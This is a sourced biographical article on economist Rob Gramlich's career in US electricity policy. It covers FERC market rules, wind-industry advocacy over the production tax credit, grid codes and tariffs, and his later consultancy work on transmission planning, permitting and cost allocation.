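# Rob Gramlich: a career in US electricity policy, from federal regulation to Grid Strategies

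## Economics training and federal regulation, to 2005

Rob Gramlich is an American economist who works on the rules for who may use the high-voltage electricity grid, what they pay for it, and who decides when to build more. He advised the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) from 2001 to 2005, then worked for the wind industry's trade association, and in 2017 founded Grid Strategies, a consultancy in the Washington area. He has long argued for large regional power markets and for more of the long-distance transmission lines they depend on.

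### Who owns and who regulates the grid

The United States has no national grid company. On Columbia Energy Exchange's *Inside New U.S. Transmission Rules*, Gramlich said the country inherited 3,000 utilities, most of them set up to serve local customers from local power plants. Utilities connected to their neighbours later, for extra reliability after some blackouts. Cities and customer cooperatives own many of these utilities, and a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, owns much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest. But in the mid-1990s, investor-owned companies served the great majority of customers, according to the economists Borenstein and Bushnell. Each company held a monopoly and handled everything itself, from generation to billing.

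Regulation is also split between the states and FERC. State commissions set retail rates, oversee the local wires, and decide on new power plants and the routes of new lines. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales of power to a company that will resell it. The Federal Power Act requires the rates for both to be "just and reasonable" and free of undue discrimination. Under section 205 of the act, a utility or grid operator files a proposal and FERC accepts or rejects it. Under section 206, FERC can impose its own rule, but it must first find the existing one unlawful. Gramlich called section 205 the much lower hurdle in *The Inaugural Podcast*, a January 2021 interview on The Energy Markets Podcast.

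FERC cannot set a household's electricity rate or order a utility to build a power plant. It has little authority over city-owned, cooperative and federal utilities, or over the separate grid that covers most of Texas. It had no say over where a transmission line could run until 2005, when Congress gave it a limited backstop power over some routes. In Latitude Media's *Why utilities were unprepared for the new wave of power demand*, Gramlich compared the federal-state split to a car in which one person works the accelerator and another steers. Some scholars would change how this authority is arranged, and Brookings' *Governing the grid for the future* (2024) argues for a Federal Grid Planning Authority. Gramlich told Columbia's interviewer that he thought fundamental reform of the Federal Power Act was neither needed nor possible, and that FERC could do a good deal with the powers it had.

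### Orders 888 and 2000

FERC's two major rules of the 1990s are the main evidence for that view. Before these rules, an independent company could build a cheaper power plant but could reach buyers only over lines owned by the utility it hoped to undercut. Congress endorsed competition among generators in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. In April 1996 FERC issued Order 888, which required the utilities it regulates to carry other companies' power under a published tariff, on the same terms they applied to their own wholesale trade. They also had to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power. A companion rule, Order 889, required them to post their spare line capacity online.

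FERC deliberately left one large gap in Order 888. The new tariff did not apply when a utility used its own lines to serve its own retail customers and charged them a single "bundled" price for power and delivery. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2002, including this gap, without ruling out that FERC might choose differently later.

The other weakness was that the utility still ran the lines. It calculated how much spare capacity they had, and rivals who doubted the figure could not easily check it. Power that crossed several territories also paid a separate toll in each, a practice the industry calls rate pancaking. Order 2000, issued in December 1999, proposed to solve both problems with regional transmission organizations (RTOs), independent bodies that would each run the lines of many utilities under a single tariff, manage congestion, watch for abuses and plan expansion. The utilities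 would still own the wires and earn a return on them.

FERC encouraged RTOs but did not require them. A utility had to file either a plan to join one or an explanation of why it had not. In an April 2006 order, FERC credited PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, with ending pancaked rates across its territory and giving buyers easier access to the cheapest power within it. Gramlich bases his own case for RTOs on market size. He told Columbia's interviewer that competition needs generators one, two or three states apart to be able to sell against each other.

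### Training and first posts

Gramlich came to electricity policy from environmental economics. He graduated from Colby College in Maine in the class of 1991, according to Colby Magazine's *Alumni at Large* (2013). Grid Strategies' *The Team* lists his degrees as a BA with honors in economics from Colby and a Master of Public Policy from the University of California, Berkeley. According to a profile in The Environmental Forum (2017), he spent a semester in Brazil, where he applied what he had learned about sustainable development, and 18 months between the two degrees at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization in Washington. He has traced his professional interest in clean energy and the grid to his senior thesis at Colby.

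Gramlich recalls that his first paper, written in 1992, was on carbon pricing. *Pollution and energy taxes* (Repetto, Dower and Gramlich, 1993), the oldest entry in Grid Strategies' list of publications, *Markets*, discusses the environmental and economic benefits of such taxes. Polluters who have to pay for the damage they do are expected to do less of it, and the government can use the revenue to cut taxes on work and investment. The article appeared in the magazine *Challenge* in the summer of 1993, when Congress dropped President Clinton's proposed tax on the energy content of fuels. In 2021 Gramlich still thought a carbon price was the more efficient policy. But he had come to think a livable planet mattered more than an elegant solution, and he supported state clean-energy policies that an economist might find untidy.

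The dates of his other early jobs are incomplete. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2020), a coalition that campaigns for more transmission, announced his appointment as its director and listed analyst posts he held in the 1990s at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the World Resources Institute, the consultancy ICF Resources, and FERC's Office of Economic Policy. It gave no specific years. He may well have worked at the laboratory as a student, since it overlooks the Berkeley campus, but that is a guess. According to The Environmental Forum, he joined FERC in 1995. If so, he was a junior economist there while the agency wrote Order 888, though none of his published biographies says that he worked on it.

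### PJM and the price of a full line

In 1999 Gramlich moved to PJM as a senior economist. Gramlich (2025) told a conference of states in the PJM region that he had monitored the early version of PJM's capacity market.

A capacity market pays power plants for being available, separately from the energy they produce. Each company that supplied customers in PJM had to own or buy enough capacity to cover its share of peak demand, plus a reserve. A plant that counted towards this total could normally sell its energy outside the region, but PJM could recall that energy when supplies ran short. In *The Role of Capacity Obligations in a Restructured Pennsylvania-New Jersey-Maryland Electricity Market*, Bowring and Gramlich (2000) found that such recalls were critical to meeting demand on several very hot days in the summer of 1999. They concluded that the capacity market was central to PJM's reliability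 in that period. This is good evidence for the value of the recall right, but weaker evidence for capacity markets in general, since it covers one summer and one region. Another design, such as letting energy prices rise until exporters chose to sell within PJM, might also have met demand.

PJM also hosted the first full trial of locational marginal pricing, which Gramlich dates to 1997. Under this system, the price at each point on the grid is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there, given what the lines can carry.

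Suppose one line joins two invented towns, Ashton and Bexley. Ashton's customers use 500 megawatts, and its plants can supply 1,000 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour and another 500 at $30. Bexley's customers use 800 megawatts, and power from its own plants costs $60 per megawatt-hour. The line can carry 300 megawatts, so the grid operator fills it with cheaper power from Ashton and runs Bexley's plants for the other 500. One more megawatt-hour would cost $20 in Ashton and $60 in Bexley, so those are the prices of power in the two towns.

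Adding 100 megawatts to the line would let 100 megawatt-hours at $20 replace 100 at $60 each hour, saving $4,000. If the line is full for 2,000 hours a year, the extra capacity saves $8 million a year, and it is worth building if it costs less than that. An economist would know to look there from the $40 price gap between the towns.

| | 300 MW line | 400 MW line | 900 MW line |
|---|---|---|---|
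| Price in Ashton, per MWh | $20 | $20 | $30 |
| Price in Bexley, per MWh | $60 | $60 | $30 |
| Cost of running the plants, per hour | $46,000 | $42,000 | $29,000 |
| Ashton customers pay, per hour | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Bexley customers pay, per hour | $48,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 |

At 400 megawatts, prices don't change, and the saving goes to whoever holds the right to collect the price difference across the line. At 900 megawatts, the bottleneck is gone. The two towns together spend $17,000 an hour less on running plants, and Bexley's bill halves. Ashton's power plants earn more, but its customers' bill rises by half because they now share the cheap power they used to have to themselves.

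After PJM, Gramlich spent 2000 and 2001 as a senior associate at PG&E National Energy Group, a power-plant and trading business with the same parent company as California's largest utility. His biographies give his title and the years but don't describe his work. The Environmental Forum's profile omits both this job and PJM, which makes it seem that he went straight from FERC analyst to chairman's adviser.

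### Pat Wood's FERC and the Standard Market Design

Pat Wood III, a Republican appointed by President George W. Bush, became chairman of FERC in September 2001. As head of the Texas state commission, he had set up a competitive power market, but he took over FERC at a bad time for such markets. California had opened its own in 1998. Its big utilities sold many of their power plants and bought most of their power at short-term prices, while the state held down what they could charge customers. In 2000 wholesale prices shot up. Traders made matters worse by gaming the rules, the state suffered rolling blackouts, and in April 2001 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy. The trading company Enron collapsed that December.

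Gramlich has put the cost to California at $40 billion. He blames the lack of hedging, meaning that nobody had bought power in advance at fixed prices for ordinary customers. Wood's staff concluded that market rules needed to be better and more uniform, while much of the country concluded that markets were dangerous. Gramlich remembers the public side of the job as "a communications challenge".

FERC published its answer in July 2002. The Standard Market Design, as it called the proposal, would have gone well beyond Order 2000:

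- Every utility under FERC's jurisdiction would hand the operation of its lines to an independent body.
- All users of the grid would take transmission service on the same terms, including utilities serving their own retail customers. This would have closed the gap in Order 888.
- Each region would run a day-ahead and a real-time energy market with locational prices, and users could hold financial rights to protect themselves against the cost of congestion.
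- An independent monitor would watch each market for abuse, and suppliers would have to secure enough capacity in advance.

Resistance was strongest in the Southeast and the Pacific Northwest, and the Ashton column in the table shows much of the reason. Both regions had cheap power, from coal and nuclear plants in the South and from federal dams in the Northwest. State commissioners there feared that a regional market would send that power to buyers elsewhere and raise prices for their own residents. Supporters could answer that the total saving was larger than the local loss, that a state could make its utilities pass export profits back to customers, and that FERC planned to let regions initially give congestion rights to existing users. These points were true, but they did not guarantee that a household in Alabama or Oregon would be better off.

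The states also objected to the proposal as a federal takeover of bundled retail service, which they had regulated. Utilities in the South wanted their own customers to keep priority on the transmission lines those customers had paid for. The Northwest also had a technical objection, which seems fair from an engineering standpoint. Water released at one dam drives the turbines at the next, and fish, irrigation and a treaty with Canada all limit when it can flow, so hourly bidding by individual plants is poorly suited to a river.

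FERC retreated in stages. Its April 2003 white paper left more to the states and allowed regions to differ. Members of Congress from the regions unhappy with the proposal still wanted to legislate a delay of several years. In July 2005, soon after Wood's departure, FERC closed the proceeding without a final rule, saying that the voluntary growth of RTOs had overtaken it. The dispute continued. When Wood and another former chairman wrote in favour of competitive power markets many years later, Power for Tomorrow's *Practical Realities of Today's Grid VS Assumptions Driving Market Design* replied that such policies were raising bills and threatening reliability. Asked in 2021 whether FERC should again seek jurisdiction over bundled transmission, Gramlich said that it should be considered and that he had not thought about it much.

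### What Gramlich did there

He was Wood's economic adviser throughout this period, and he has said that he worked on the Standard Market Design. It is hard to say which parts were his, because only commissioners sign orders and his published biographies describe the work in broad terms. According to the wind association's announcement of his departure in 2017, reprinted in Evwind's *Long-time wind industry leader Rob Gramlich departs to open firm*, he worked for Wood on setting up RTOs and developing transmission infrastructure policy.

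ERRA's speaker biography, *Gramlich, Rob*, credits him with a key role at FERC in creating two RTOs, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the Southwest Power Pool, and in the original market designs of six grid operators, including California's and New York's. The claim about the RTOs is consistent with the dates, since FERC approved both while he was advising Wood. But California's market opened in 1998 and New York's in 1999, before Wood arrived, so any part he had in their original designs must date from his years as a staff analyst.

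Gramlich told Latitude Media that he counts MISO and the Southwest Power Pool as the period's successes, and much of the West and the Southeast as its failures. He estimated that the two RTOs cover 20 to 25 states. He said the Southwest Power Pool at times gets up to 90 percent of its energy from renewable sources and would be nowhere close to that without a regional operator. The windy plains and federal tax credits must also have contributed, though it is hard to see how a patchwork of small systems could have absorbed so much wind.

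In 2003, FERC standardized the procedure for connecting new power plants to the grid. Gramlich has since criticized the rules, saying they suited a time when the grid had spare capacity and developers were building only gas plants.

Gramlich described his role at FERC most clearly two decades later, when he told a Senate committee that his job under a Republican chairman had been "to seek bipartisan consensus on electric industry policies" (*Testimony of Rob Gramlich*, 2025). That description suited his purpose, since he was asking senators of both parties to support transmission, but it is plausible. By law, no more than three of FERC's five commissioners may belong to one party, and the fight over the Standard Market Design divided the country much more by region than by party. An adviser who could gauge support in both parties would have been useful. However, agreement within the commission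 was of limited help when the opposition came from state capitals and Congress.

FERC gave Gramlich its Exemplar of Public Service award in 2005. UNC's *Rob Gramlich* reproduces the citation, which honours "a distinguished career in pursuit of the vision, mission, and values" of the agency and mentions no specific order or project. Wood stepped down that year, and Gramlich left to run the American Wind Energy Association's policy program.

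## Policy work for the wind industry, 2005 to early 2017

Gramlich began at the American Wind Energy Association (AWEA) with transmission policy, and his job grew to cover state and federal legislation, regulation and communications. He also set up the association's research team. *Wind energy CEO resigns from group* (Williams, 2012) gave 1 January 2013 as the date of Denise Bode's departure. Gramlich was interim chief executive from that date until Tom Kiernan took over on 28 May (*Meet Tom Kiernan, The Man Tasked With Leading The U.S. Wind Industry*, North American Windpower, 2013). He then went back to policy and was senior vice president for government and public affairs when he left in early 2017 to start his own firm.

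US wind capacity grew from 7 gigawatts to more than 80 during his time at AWEA. According to the association's farewell notice in Evwind, he led four successful campaigns to extend the industry's main tax credit. AWEA says the credit brought in over $128 billion of private investment and over 100,000 jobs.

His share of this is impossible to work out. Wind capacity was already growing by about 20 percent a year before he arrived, and at that rate 7 gigawatts would have become about 62 in 12 years. In an April 2005 proposal, FERC attributed the growth to better technology and economics, state renewable energy mandates, the tax credit and high natural gas prices (Federal Register, 2005). Gramlich also worked alongside other lobbyists and more than a thousand member companies. Congress renewed the credit in large bills with many other purposes, and the one it passed in December 2015 also lifted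 the ban on crude oil exports.

### The wind grid code

FERC wrote its 2003 rules for connecting large power plants with conventional generators in mind, and in 2004 it added a blank appendix for other technologies. AWEA petitioned FERC in May 2004 to adopt a wind standard, while Gramlich was still advising FERC's chairman.

The main issue was how a wind farm should respond when the voltage drops. If a tree falls on a line and short-circuits it, voltage nearby collapses for a fraction of a second until circuit breakers cut off the damaged section. Many early turbines disconnected to avoid damage. That mattered little when wind farms were small and few, but losing a line and a large wind farm at once may make the grid unstable.

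FERC's first rule, in June 2005, required wind farms to stay connected when voltage fell to 15 percent of normal, but only where a utility's study showed a need. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which set the industry's reliability standards, objected that a fault close to a wind farm could reduce the voltage to zero. AWEA and NERC negotiated a joint proposal, and FERC adopted it "without modification" in its December 2005 order (Federal Register, 2005). After a transition period for turbines already on order, every new large wind farm had to stay connected at zero voltage for up to nine cycles, or 0.15 seconds.

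This rule was stricter than the one AWEA started with. In exchange, the industry got nearly the same rule everywhere, so manufacturers did not have to redesign turbines for each utility. AWEA credits Gramlich with leading its advocacy on the code, though its executive director, Randall Swisher, spoke for the association in FacilitiesNet's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Green Light on Wind Energy Grid Code*.

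Wind farms also remained exempt from having to be able to supply reactive power, which supports voltage, unless a study showed that the grid needed it. Groups representing cooperative and city-owned utilities complained that the exemption shifted costs to consumers and other generators. They had a point, and FERC ended the exemption for new wind farms in 2016.

### Imbalance charges and conditional firm service

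A generator that sends power over another company's lines tells the operator in advance how much it will deliver each hour. If it delivers less, the operator makes up the difference from other plants and bills the generator an imbalance charge. Order 888 allowed customers' demand to differ from schedule by up to 1.5 percent, and several utilities applied similar terms to generators. Beyond that limit, utilities often charged penalties at multiples of the energy price.

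A wind farm that scheduled 100 megawatts but has wind for only 80 can't make up the difference, as a gas plant could by burning more gas, so a penalty for the shortfall raises its costs without making its schedules more accurate. FERC concluded in 2005 that such charges discriminated unduly against weather-driven plants, and it proposed a wider 10 percent band for them. According to its *Imbalance Provisions for Intermittent Resources* (2007), FERC dropped the proposal because Order 890, issued in February 2007, had dealt with the problem.

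Order 890 based the charges on the cost of replacement power and set three bands, with higher rates for larger errors. Wind farms were exempt from the highest band. If replacement power cost $50 per megawatt-hour, a large shortfall would cost $100 per megawatt-hour under an older tariff with a penalty of twice the energy price. Under Order 890, a gas plant in the top band would pay 125 percent of the replacement cost, or $62.50, and a wind farm would pay at most 110 percent, or $55. The wind farm would still pay for the energy it failed to deliver, but other customers might bear some of the cost of keeping spare plants ready.

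In 2012, FERC's Order 764 let generators update their schedules every 15 minutes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Finalizes Rule to Facilitate the Integration* (2012) describes. This was arguably the better remedy because forecasts made closer to delivery are more accurate, which reduces the imbalance itself.

Order 890 also changed how utilities sold space on their lines. Before a bank will lend, a developer usually needs long-term firm service, a right to use the line that the utility can interrupt only in an emergency. Under the old rules, a utility had to refuse a request for firm service if the line lacked room in even one hour of the year. The developer could then pay to upgrade the line or accept non-firm service, which the utility could interrupt at any time.

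Paying for transmission upgrades was harder for wind developers than for gas developers. Wind developers have to build where the wind is, while gas developers can often build close to customers. A wind farm also produces only about a third of what it would at constant full output, so it has fewer megawatt-hours over which to spread the cost of an upgrade. Stoel Rives' *FERC Creates New Transmission Service Rules for Wind Energy* says wind advocates had promoted conditional firm service, which gives the customer firm rights except in periods named in the contract. If a line is full for 100 hours a year, the wind farm gets firm service for the other 8,660. In many regions, the line is full on hot summer afternoons, when the wind is often weak.

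AWEA says Gramlich led the industry's work on these tariff reforms. The reforms improved the use of existing lines but did little to get new ones built.

### The 20 percent study and Order 1000

Gramlich's chapter on new transmission lines appeared in *20% Wind Energy by 2030*, a study the Department of Energy produced with the wind industry and national laboratories and published in 2008. AWEA says he led the industry's work on the study, and it gave him its Technical Achievement award for the chapter.

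The study asked what it would take for wind to supply a fifth of US electricity by 2030. Analysts used a computer model that chose the cheapest mix of power plants and lines in each region, required it to reach 20 percent wind, and compared the result with a future in which nobody built any more wind farms. This makes the study a test of feasibility and cost, and it was never a forecast. Its main results were:

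- The country would need about 305 gigawatts of wind, 54 of them offshore, and would have to build more than 16 gigawatts a year from 2018.
- It would need over 12,000 miles of new transmission lines, at a cost of about $20 billion in present value.
- The whole power system would cost about 2 percent more than without new wind, or roughly 50 cents a month per household.
- Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 would be 825 million tonnes lower.

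Construction ran ahead of this path in the early years and then fell behind. In 2025 wind supplied about 10 percent of US electricity, with roughly half the capacity in the scenario. 2020 is the only year in which the country built more than 16 gigawatts, and it has only a small fraction of the scenario's offshore capacity. Electricity demand also grew much more slowly than assumed in the study, so reaching 20 percent would take less wind power than projected. Even so, wind output would have to double by 2030, and the country will almost certainly miss the goal. Cheap shale gas, which the study did not account for, and the difficulty of building long transmission lines are part of the reason.

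That difficulty is largely about who pays. In InfrastructureUSA's *Rob Gramlich on The Infra Blog*, Gramlich complained that "everybody wants infrastructure but nobody wants to pay for it". A transmission line from Kansas to Illinois helps customers in several states, and each state has a reason to wait for the others to fund it.

FERC's Order 1000, issued in July 2011, required utilities to plan transmission lines as a region and to consider needs created by public policy, such as state renewable mandates. Each region also had to agree in advance on a way to split costs roughly in line with benefits, and could not charge customers who received no benefit. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2014. The order did not require anyone to build a line, and it required little more than coordination between regions.

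Some critics thought customers were already paying too much for transmission lines for wind power. Michaels (2013), an economist at California State University, Fullerton, and the free-market Institute for Energy Research, counted about $22 billion of transmission for wind since 2008, including $7 billion in Texas. He argued that much of it would have been unnecessary without wind power. He made this argument at a hearing on the production tax credit, where Gramlich was the wind industry's witness.

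### The production tax credit

Congress created the wind production tax credit in 1992. In 2013 the credit cut a wind farm owner's tax bill by 2.3 cents for every kilowatt-hour ($23 per megawatt-hour) the farm produced in its first ten years. Congress usually renewed it for only a year or two at a time, and sometimes let it lapse first. In January 2013 Congress extended the credit for a year and required projects only to begin construction by the deadline, rather than to be in operation.

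In his October 2013 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Oversight of the Wind Energy Production Tax Credit*, Gramlich called the credit "a tremendous success". Owners receive the credit only once their turbines produce power, and officials do not choose who gets it. He said wind had been the largest source of new generating capacity in 2012, about 550 US factories were making turbines and parts, and the cost of wind energy had fallen 43 percent in four years. He also argued that utilities should diversify because they commit to plants for 30 years without knowing future fuel prices. Orders stopped when the credit was about to expire in 2012, and the industry installed only 1.6 megawatts, about one turbine, in the first half of 2013.

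That last figure overstates the credit's effect, since developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. Michaels cited estimates that wind's cost had fallen to about $50 per megawatt-hour in 2005 and then risen to about $80 by 2010, so some of the later 43 percent fall only reversed that increase.

Critics first complained about the cost to taxpayers. Gramlich said the credit cost less than $2 billion a year and drove over $20 billion of annual investment. The two figures cover different projects, because a wind farm built in one year collects credits for ten. The industry built about 13 gigawatts in 2012. Those wind farms would earn roughly $8 billion in credits over ten years if they ran at the average output Michaels cited, 32 percent of capacity. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Oversight of the Wind Energy Production Tax Credit* (2013),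 Congress's tax analysts put the cost of a one-year extension for wind at $6.2 billion and a five-year extension at $18.5 billion.

Michaels argued more broadly that the wind industry was mature. It had passed 45 gigawatts by 2011, and a dozen manufacturers competed to supply it. He said Congress could encourage innovation by funding research, whereas this credit paid owners to run turbines of any design. Most states, he added, had mandates that guaranteed wind a market even without the credit. He also objected to counting wind jobs without subtracting the jobs lost elsewhere when customers and taxpayers pay more.

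Gramlich replied that states had already met most of their mandates, so the mandates would have little effect over the next few years. He said the remaining requirement was 28 gigawatts, while Michaels's written testimony gave about 70. When the subcommittee's chairman, James Lankford, asked how to separate the effect of the credit from that of the mandates, Michaels said he did not know how to do so. His answer weakens both his own claim that the mandates were responsible for wind's growth and Gramlich's claim that the investment would not have occurred without the credit.

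Gramlich had cited another precedent that March, when he told a different House subcommittee that tax credits played a major role in making shale gas cheap. Asked for evidence, Gramlich (2013) cited a 1980 credit for unconventional fuels. That credit is a good example of a subsidy for a young technology, but Congress closed it to wells drilled after 1992, while the wind credit was already 21 years old by 2013.

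### Why a wind farm may bid below zero

The most technical complaint concerned negative prices. When an area has more power than customers can use or the lines can carry away, the price there can fall below zero, and generators pay to keep producing. A wind farm has almost no running costs, so without the credit it would shut down only once the price went negative, but with the credit it can still make money by staying on. The table shows the hourly result, before income tax, for a wind farm producing 100 megawatt-hours.

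| Market price per MWh | Market revenue | Tax credit | Total with credit | Total without credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | $2,300 | $4,300 | $2,000 |
| −$10 | −$1,000 | $2,300 | $1,300 | −$1,000 |
| −$23 | −$2,300 | $2,300 | $0 | −$2,300 |
| −$30 | −$3,000 | $2,300 | −$700 | −$3,000 |

The true break-even price was even lower, at about −$35, because the owner paid no tax on the credit but could deduct a negative price as a business loss at the 35 percent corporate tax rate of the time.

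Other generators get the same price, so a nuclear plant that produces 1,000 megawatts and cannot easily slow down loses $10,000 an hour when the price is −$10 per megawatt-hour. At the hearing, Representative Blake Farenthold quoted the head of Texas's utility commission, Donna Nelson, who said negative prices in west Texas were discouraging investment in new power plants. Michaels agreed, and said at least three other regional grids were starting to have the same problem. The public may also get poor value in those hours. If the wind farm displaces a coal plant, it saves fuel and reduces pollution, but if it displaces another wind farm or a nuclear plant, taxpayers spend $23 per megawatt-hour and save almost nothing. Paying only for output, the feature Gramlich praised, causes these problems, whereas a credit for building the wind farm would not.

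The wind industry usually replied that negative prices were mostly a local problem, caused by congested transmission lines and by power plants that could not reduce their output. Results in Texas lent some support to this. The state's grid operator curtailed about 17 percent of potential wind output in 2009 but only about half a percent in 2014, after $7 billion of new transmission lines to the windy west of the state were finished. Negative prices also became rarer there, though they returned as developers built more wind and solar farms.

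When asked how long the industry still needed the credit, Gramlich pointed to an AWEA letter that suggested six years, under certain assumptions. Lankford worried that the industry would then ask for six more. In December 2015 Congress adopted a phase-out through 2019, but it later extended the credit again and restored its full value in 2022. A July 2025 law ended the credit for new wind farms, except those starting construction by 4 July 2026 or entering service by the end of 2027.

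## Founding Grid Strategies and leading Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, from 2017

Gramlich launched Grid Strategies on 15 February 2017. In the AWEA notice that Evwind reprinted, he said he wanted to work on grid issues full time again because he believed he could "make the biggest impact" there. AWEA was among the firm's first clients, so he kept working for the wind industry as a consultant.

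### The firm and its clients

Grid Strategies lists 15 people on its staff page, several of whom came from the agencies and grid operators whose rules the firm tries to change. Gretchen Kershaw, the chief operating officer, spent twelve years at FERC. Richard Doying worked at PG&E National Energy Group at the same time as Gramlich, then spent twenty years at MISO. Michael Goggin came from AWEA and has written nearly a hundred filings to FERC. The staff publish studies, testify before state commissions, comment on proposed federal rules and run coalitions.

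In 2021 Gramlich listed the firm's clients as large energy buyers, clean energy companies and their trade associations, advocacy groups, state governments, consumer groups, research organizations, grid operators and universities. Daniel Moore wrote in a September 2024 interview for Axios that Gramlich also advised electric utilities and congressional offices. The large buyers include technology companies that want carbon-free power for their data centers.

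Most of these clients want more transmission. Developers need lines to reach customers, large buyers want cheap clean power, and utilities earn a return on what they build. Consumer groups have more reason to ask whether a line is worth its cost. When the firm concludes that the country needs more transmission, it agrees with most of the clients who pay it, so readers have reason to check which benefits a study counts and who would bear the costs. Much of the data is public, which makes this easier.

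Gramlich usually addresses possible conflicts of interest by disclosing them. In 2021, he told a House subcommittee that he was speaking for himself and pointed out which provisions his coalitions supported. Grid Strategies also graded regional transmission planning for Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (ACEG), and most regions got a C, D or F. In early 2024, he said on Energy Central's podcast that the firm had tried to be "very objective" by marking whether each region followed each practice. This method limits bias in the grading, but the firm still chose which practices to count.

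### ACEG and two other coalitions

Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (ACEG) brings together business, labor, consumer and environmental groups that want a larger high-voltage grid. Gramlich spent three years there as a senior adviser and director, and in January 2020 he succeeded John Jimison, who was retiring after about eight years in charge. Gramlich remained president of Grid Strategies. Christina Hayes, a lawyer who had worked at FERC, succeeded him at ACEG in 2022.

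Grid Strategies' website calls Gramlich a co-founder of Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (ACEG), but ACEG did not call him that when it announced his appointment. By the coalition's dates, Jimison had been running it for about five years before Gramlich became an adviser. Gramlich may have helped to start it while he was at AWEA, but the evidence for that is his own firm's biography.

For about two years, he led both the coalition and the firm that wrote some of its reports. Jay Caspary, Goggin and Gramlich wrote one of them, *Disconnected*, which criticized the rules for connecting new power plants. House committee staff cited it in their memo for the June 2021 hearing where Gramlich testified.

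ACEG and the American Council on Renewable Energy launched the Macro Grid Initiative in 2020 to campaign for very large transmission lines between regions. In a June 2021 Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast, *Why Is It So Hard to Build the Electric Grid*, Gramlich cited a national laboratory study of the link between the eastern and western grids. The link can carry one or two gigawatts, and he said the best size in the study's model was 30 or 40. Models of this kind minimize total cost and do not account for whether each state would agree to pay its share.

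He also ran the WATT Coalition, which promotes grid-enhancing technologies, until his colleague Julia Selker took over. The coalition works on three of them:

- Dynamic line ratings. A line can carry only as much power as it can without overheating, and wind cools it. Operators who measure the weather can safely send more power on a windy day.
- Power flow control. Devices on the grid push power off a full line and onto one with room.
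- Topology optimization. Software works out which switches to open or close so that power flows around a bottleneck, much as a navigation app routes drivers around traffic.

Gramlich said Britain, Belgium and other countries use these technologies more because their utilities have different incentives. A US utility earns a return on the capital it invests, so a cheap device that postpones an expensive line can reduce its profit. However, dynamic ratings add little on a hot, still afternoon, when demand may be at its highest, and rerouting power works only if another line has spare capacity. By November 2026, more states were requiring utilities to study advanced transmission technologies, according to Utility Dive's *Transmission*.

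### The June 2021 testimony

Gramlich (2021) told the House Energy Subcommittee on 29 June that transmission faced three barriers: planning, permitting and paying.

His most striking evidence came from the winter storm of February 2021. Texas used all 800 megawatts of its import capacity and still had severe outages, while MISO, a neighbouring grid operator, imported 15,000 megawatts from systems to the east and had only limited disruptions. At the peak, the Texas grid operator cut off about 20,000 megawatts of demand, so imports on MISO's scale could have covered roughly 70 percent of the shortfall. However, Texas ran short mainly because power plants and gas wells froze, and better insulation would have prevented some of that for less money than new lines. The grid operator to the north was also ordering blackouts, so new lines would have had to reach well beyond Texas's immediate neighbours.

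He also told the subcommittee that 844 gigawatts of proposed power plants were waiting in interconnection queues, compared with 1,100 gigawatts of capacity at all existing US plants. The 844-gigawatt figure is good evidence that the process was slow, but it greatly overstates how much new power the country was missing. Most projects in the queues never get built. One reason, which Gramlich had explained on the Kleinman podcast recorded eleven days earlier, is that developers file several requests in different places and hope to get lucky with one.

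He said that grid operators mostly waited for individual power plants to ask for a connection, then made only the upgrades each one needed. They also planned separately for reliability, cheaper power and new plants, even though one well-chosen line could serve all three. Big lines cost less per megawatt than many small upgrades. Texas had instead built its western lines before the wind farms, and the lines filled up sooner than expected.

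Planning between regions was even weaker. A line joining two regions had to pass each region's own review and then a joint one, all with different criteria. Gramlich called this the "triple hurdle".

If a transmission line is built early and the expected power plants are never built, customers pay for an unused line. Gramlich accepts that forecasts are uncertain, and told Energy Central that planners should at least build what they would be unlikely to regret, based on known needs.

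### Who decides where a line goes

Gramlich objected to state control over routes because a single state, or sometimes a county, could block a line that served many states, whereas developers of interstate gas pipelines could get their permits from the federal government.

The states' case for keeping the power to approve transmission lines is strongest where a line crosses a state mainly to serve customers elsewhere. The New England Clean Energy Connect runs through western Maine to bring hydropower from Quebec to Massachusetts. Maine's voters rejected it in 2021, although a court later let construction resume. The Environmental Law Institute's *Even Without New Legislation, Plenty to Do* named it as the kind of "important but embattled" project that FERC could approve over local opposition. For people in Maine who voted against the line, the prospect of being overruled by FERC was a good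 reason to keep the decision in the state.

Gramlich supported federal money to help states take part in reviews, and he has said that advocates for new lines should first be able to show they have made full use of the existing ones. These ideas might reduce opposition, but if a state still rejected a line, he favored federal authority. He suggested that developers of multi-state lines of 1,000 megawatts or more could apply directly to FERC.

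### Who pays for it

Gramlich called large regional lines "a classic public good", like national defense and interstate highways, which everyone uses but nobody wants to pay for alone. The country's 330 transmission owners could recover the cost of local lines through their rates but had no working way to do so for long interstate lines.

Private developers will tend to build too little transmission. They do build some lines, because a line is not a pure public good. Its owner can sell the right to use it, and it can fill up. But in the example of Ashton and Bexley, the 900-megawatt line saves the most and also removes the price difference between the towns, so an owner who relied on that difference for income would earn nothing.

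FERC's rule is that costs should roughly follow benefits, but the benefits are hard to measure. Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that planners usually count what is easy to quantify, such as cheaper power delivered to a particular utility's territory. Gramlich wants them to also count protection from rare storms and progress towards state and corporate clean-energy goals, which would justify more lines and spread their cost more widely.

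States without such goals object to paying for their neighbours' climate policies. Canary Media's *Landmark transmission reform could dramatically speed US energy transition* reports that in 2024, 17 Republican attorneys general threatened to sue over any rule that amounted to "socializing the costs" of connecting renewable energy. Gramlich replies that customers across a region benefit from reliability whatever their state's climate policy, and that the states in MISO agreed on how to share the cost of a large set of lines. His point about reliability is a good reason to charge everyone for that part of a line's value, but not for the rest. If a line mainly helps Illinois meet a renewable mandate, a household in Indiana can fairly complain about sharing its full cost.

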